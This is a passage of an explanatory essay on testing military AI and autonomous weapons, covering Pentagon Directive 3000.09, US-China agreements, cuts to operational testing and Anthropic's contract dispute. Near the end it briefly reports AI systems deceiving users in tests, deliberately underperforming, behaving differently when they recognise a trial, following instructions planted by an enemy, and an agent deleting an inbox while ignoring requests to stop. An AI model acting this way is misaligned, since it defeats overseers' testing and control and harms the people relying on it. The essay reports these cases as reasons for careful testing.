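Horowitz and Scharre raise the main objection to their own testing measures, which is that if the measures succeed, a rival's weapons will have fewer accidents but will also be more effective in a war. They say a state must weigh the danger of accidents against the danger of more effective enemy weapons, but they do not attempt to do so.

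Suppose states A and B patrol the same strait, and B's armed drones sometimes mistake A's boats for attackers. If A publishes its testing methods and B copies them, B's drones will make a tenth as many wrongful attacks. They will also become better at hitting the right targets, so a war would do A 10% more harm.

In peacetime, let there be a 1% chance each year that one side starts a war on purpose. B's untested drones attack one of A's boats about once a year, and each such attack has a 2% chance of starting a war. If W is what a war against the untested drones would cost A, its expected yearly loss from war is:

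- if B does not copy the tests: (0.01 + 1 × 0.02) × W = 0.03W
- if B copies them: (0.01 + 0.1 × 0.02) × 1.1W ≈ 0.013W

Helping B cuts A's expected loss by more than half, even without counting the boats saved. This result depends mostly on how often B's untested drones would have attacked by accident without that help. If they would have done so less than about once in 18 years, A would do better to keep its methods secret.

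Once a war has begun, accidents can no longer start it, and better testing by B raises A's losses from W to 1.1W. A would then mostly prefer B's drones to fail. It would still have some interest in their reliability, because a faulty drone might sink a neutral ship, break a ceasefire or hit something that B considers part of its nuclear forces. But A is unlikely to teach B how to test its drones while the two are at war.

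War also changes how each state views its own testing. Horowitz and Scharre see little downside to six more months of trials in peacetime, when the delay holds back a weapon that nobody is using yet. In wartime, soldiers may die during those months for lack of the new weapon, so a shorter test program can be reasonable. States would therefore have to establish these measures in peacetime and could not count on them to last through a war. Horowitz likewise thinks an incidents agreement would work best in peacetime.

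As a partial remedy, the paper proposes sharing only general information about procedures. This would do less to improve a rival's weapons, but it would probably also do less to improve safety. In 2026, Horowitz suggested looking for a modern equivalent of permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, which make a weapon safer without making it more powerful. He acknowledged that it was technically unclear how this could work for AI.

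Part of the difficulty is that safety and effectiveness often depend on the same capability. A drone that is better at recognizing friendly ships is usually better at recognizing enemy ones too. A timer that shuts a drone down after an hour is more like a nuclear lock because it limits the damage from a fault without improving the drone's aim.

### What states agreed to, 2023 to 2026

None of the international steps that followed legally binds a state to test its weapons. The closest is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department launched in February 2023, while Horowitz was at the Pentagon. It calls on states to test military AI rigorously throughout its life, but does not define rigorous testing or give anyone the right to check. Horowitz says sixty countries have endorsed it and credits it with starting to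 create shared norms. Neither China nor Russia was among the first to endorse it. In the 2021 paper's terms, it is a joint public statement, and it has the same weakness as other such statements, because a government can sign it without changing its behavior.

Agreements between the United States and China have mostly dealt with human control and communication. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after Xi met President Donald Trump in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

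China's list of the results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), also includes the dialogue and the channel, with the next exchange due in November. It adds a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but contains no commitment on testing.

The channel resembles the hotline that Horowitz and Scharre had suggested as part of an incidents agreement, although the announcement does not limit it to weapons. One government could use it to tell the other that a drone's attack was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack might say the same thing, and Horowitz points out that it is hard to show that a software failure was genuine. A state that had already been open about its testing might be easier to believe, so the channel would probably be more useful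 alongside the testing measures than alone.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The narrower version might not cover a single air defense battery or patrol drone, and Horowitz and Scharre fear that small incidents of that kind could grow into a war. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

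Even the broader version would not require anyone to test a weapon or teach its operators about known faults, and human approval did not prevent the Tornado shootdown.

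## Pentagon testing rules and the dispute over frontier AI models, 2023 to 2026

No treaty obliges the United States to test its autonomous weapons, so the rules that matter most are the Pentagon's own. The current version of Directive 3000.09 took effect on January 25, 2023, and came from an office that Horowitz then directed. He told reporters that the update made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and that the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Scharre told Breaking Defense (2023) that it put in place the mechanics for carrying out reviews.

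### What the 2023 directive requires

The Department of Defense requires realistic testing of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the directive covers, including those bought through a fast-track process. If an autonomous weapon needs senior approval, its developers must also show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct any bad behavior that appears in service.

The 2012 rule on retesting after software changes remains, and the service that owns the weapon must also monitor changes in its operating environment. If an enemy starts using a new kind of decoy, the old test results may no longer apply, even though the software has not changed.

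The review by three senior officials also remains, and an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The 2023 version added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, as long as the weapons fire only at objects, not people. The deputy secretary of defense can still waive the review for urgent military need. But the waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so a weapon that skipped the review would still need trials, though the three officials would not have to confirm the results.

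The directive still sets no specific standard for passing tests. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission, and leaves work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to an under secretary.

The directive's best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander may exercise the required judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to send a weapon. The directive also explains how a weapon that selects its own targets can be approved. Horowitz said in 2023 that it did not prohibit developing any particular weapon. In his 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, he added that the law of war and the Pentagon's guidance on the use of force, rather than the directive, keep people involved in decisions to use force. They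 hold a person responsible whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or a drone.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive explains what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The vagueness lets one policy cover both a missile defense system and a loitering munition, which give operators very different amounts of time to decide. It also makes the requirement hard to test, because a tester needs to know what the operator must be able to see, understand and stop.

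Outsiders can't easily learn how officials apply the phrase. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### Josh Wallin's report and the dogfighting program

Testers may lack the means to do the realistic testing that a directive requires. CNAS researcher Josh Wallin addresses this problem in *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, March 2025), where he argues that test and evaluation must become a quick, repeated process to keep pace with the technology.

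Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at the report's launch that AI may need updates within hours or days during a war because the enemy adapts. Military software used to be upgraded every couple of years, which left time for several stages of trials. Shanahan suggested qualifying people in front-line units to test updates themselves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

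Such a unit would struggle to show that an updated weapon was safe. Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the unit had one day to check an update, it would have to complete a simulated trial roughly every three seconds, unless it could show that the update had left most of the weapon's behavior unchanged.

Several of Wallin's eight recommendations would bring people and information together earlier. He wants contracts to require companies to share how they designed a system, and operators to work with developers from the start. He also wants the department to provide simulators whose accuracy it has checked, and to turn its principles for responsible AI into measures that testers can apply. But he is wary of too much procedure. He thinks a personnel tool shouldn't face the same tests as a weapon, so he wants the department to identify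 the traits that make a system unusually hard to assess.

His main example is a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop AI that could fly a fighter in a dogfight. In August 2020 one of the AI pilots beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022, less than three years after the algorithms were flying only simulated jets. The aircraft carried safety pilots who could switch the AI off. Wallin said that many of the novel behaviors that had excited the developers in simulation led these pilots to switch it off, ending the test.

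The program's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, gave Breaking Defense a milder account that December, reporting no "major problems", only "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The two accounts are compatible, because a pilot might switch off the AI during a dangerous maneuver or during a good tactic that only looks dangerous from the cockpit. The simulator's score could not distinguish these cases, because it counted victories and not whether a person on board would let the maneuver continue.

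The flights also showed that a military can test AI quickly and carefully. Edwards Air Force Base described them as the first use of machine learning in flight-critical systems. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of almost 5,000 per flight. If those lines had the error rates that Scharre cites for rigorously tested code, each flight would have carried about 0.5 to 2.4 new errors. A highly trained pilot was aboard to catch any that mattered, a safeguard that a fully autonomous weapon in combat would lack.

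### Cuts to the operational test office

Two months after Wallin's report appeared, the Pentagon cut back the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees much of this work. The director approves the operational test plans for major programs and reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense. Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use a system in realistic combat conditions. It follows developmental testing, which engineers use to find and fix problems while they are still building the system.

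In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that slowed the fielding of weapons, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. A reasonable argument for the cut is that the armed services run most of the trials themselves, so a second layer of oversight can delay a weapon without finding much new.

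Critics answer that a service has a reason to be lenient when it tests a weapon it wants. In War on the Rocks (2025), the last two directors of the office warned of the risks of fielding software-defined systems without rigorous testing. The Patriot's history gives some support to both sides. The Army's failure to fix the known fault behind the Tornado shootdown is a reason to have someone outside the service who can insist on a fix. But the independent test office already existed when the shootdown happened in 2003.

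The department's research and engineering staff continued to work on testing, issuing the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) in September. But developmental testers cannot fully replace operational testers, because some faults appear only when ordinary crews use a weapon under pressure. In 2026 the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting the operational test office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

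### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026 the reliability of frontier models became an issue in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, partly because it considered frontier models "not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, according to Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen thinks the dispute left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to set such limits.

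Horowitz thought Anthropic was probably right about the technology. He found it hard to imagine a weapon run by a large language model passing the Pentagon's own review, and he pointed out that nobody had yet worked out how to test such models for uses where a mistake could kill. But he called the dispute unnecessary because, as far as he knew, the Pentagon was not trying to build such a weapon. Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle either.

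He also complained that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means. The phrase could cover the Phalanx, a ship's gun that has been able to fire at incoming missiles by algorithm since the 1980s, or a munition that searches an area for anything matching its images of Russian tanks. Some Ukrainian drones fly the last kilometer by themselves when jamming cuts their radio link, and the directive classifies them by whether the pilot had already chosen the target. A company that bans "fully autonomous weapons" without defining the term leaves its customer to guess which of these systems it means.

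In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026), Scharre responds to the contract dispute by treating it as less fundamental than the problem of keeping control of a war fought at machine speed. He expects drone swarms to overwhelm human defenders, who will then hand more of the defense to machines. As machines take over more tasks, from analyzing intelligence to choosing targets, people will no longer be able to check everything and will have to trust the system. He does not think the models are reliable enough for that yet, because they invent facts, give users the answers they want and can follow instructions an enemy has planted in their data.

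He uses two cyberweapons to illustrate the value of built-in limits. Stuxnet, which targeted Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards prevented collateral damage. The Russian NotPetya worm had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage after it spread beyond Ukraine in 2017.

### Where Horowitz and Scharre differ

Neither Scharre nor Horowitz opposes the Pentagon's use of AI. Scharre wants it to adopt AI faster, and he blames slow bureaucracy and purchasing, not ethical rules, for the delay. Both worry about people trusting machines too much, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, but they disagree about where that trust is most dangerous.

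Horowitz is not very worried about a rogue American drone swarm. He argues that militaries are cautious about weapons because soldiers' lives depend on them. He worries more about senior leaders who know little about AI and rely on decision aids such as the Maven Smart System, a dashboard that combines intelligence for commanders and may come to recommend courses of action. Soldiers in the field are restrained by training and standard procedures that their leaders may lack. The directive does little to address this risk because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons.

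Scharre worries about the weapons too, since an enemy's speed could push even a cautious military to give up supervision. The race to the bottom that he and Horowitz described in 2021 is a reason to doubt that military caution will be enough. Shanahan likewise warned in 2025 that rushing systems into the field for fear of losing to China would mean discovering on the battlefield that they don't work as intended. Horowitz's confidence is easier to justify in peacetime, when a military has time to wait for test results, and it assumes that the Pentagon follows its own rules.

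Human Rights Watch has campaigned since 2012 for a ban on weapons that attack without meaningful human control, partly because it thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person. It would still object to these weapons if Scharre's and Horowitz's concerns about reliability were resolved. A perfect test record would weaken Anthropic's objection, however, because that objection was about the state of the technology.

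### The order to update the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. The text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders the secretary to issue a new version and review it every year, although news coverage described a review. The update must fit a policy of faster adoption, which also requires testing and AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) described the update as still pending in late July. No new version appears to be public as of early December, and whether the Pentagon met the deadline is unconfirmed.

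Horowitz supported an update in principle because the technology was changing so fast, and he thought a clearer text would help the public understand the policy. He saw more continuity than change in the memorandum overall, but he questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

The memorandum also forbids arrangements that would let a company disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is largely a response to the Anthropic dispute, but it also matters for testing, because the trial results would not cover a model that the supplier quietly substituted afterward.

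In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, so that no administration could drop it on its own. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. Records of near misses would be especially useful, because serious accidents are too rare to provide much evidence of a weapon's failure rate. The draft would make the shrunken operational test office responsible for checking performance in realistic conditions.

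In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reported in October that a congressional watchdog had found Pentagon AI projects that did not closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects it surveyed included weapons for recognizing targets and for seeing through camouflage.

### More capable models and reliable weapons

Horowitz and Scharre claimed in 2021 that a machine cannot interpret broad guidance as a ship's captain can, but this is out of date as a statement about AI in general. The strongest models of late 2026 can work out what a person wants from a loosely worded request and carry out a long series of steps. Given an order to defend a territorial claim, such a model could weigh the order against the risk of war and explain its choice.

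The claim still fits many weapons in service because they run older, rule-based software. An autonomous weapon generally has no data link, so it can't use a model in a distant data center. In March 2026, Horowitz was doubtful about putting a large language model on board, but smaller models and better chips could make that feasible.

A model may understand an order but not carry it out reliably. The June memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. Both differ from capability. Suppose a new model handles 990 of 1,000 encounters at sea correctly and fires wrongly in the other ten. An older program handles only 700 correctly, but in the other 300 it holds its fire and calls its operator. The older program is less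 capable but safer. Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement as its commander intended must break it off or ask for instructions, as the older program does.

Language models are also harder to test than the Patriot's software. They accept almost any text or image, so testers cannot list every condition the models might meet, and the same input may produce different answers. Scharre adds that some AI systems, unlike ordinary software, have deceived users in test settings or deliberately performed badly on tests. If a model can distinguish a trial from a real engagement and acts differently in each, even 30,000 trials without a failure are little evidence of how it will behave in war.

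Scharre's evidence dates from early 2026 or before, and some of it is anecdotal, such as the AI agent that deleted a Meta researcher's inbox and ignored requests to stop. It doesn't establish how often the models of late 2026 fail, and they may do much better. High scores in mathematics or programming wouldn't establish their failure rate either. A military would have to measure it with the model installed in the weapon, under jamming and deception, and again after each significant update.
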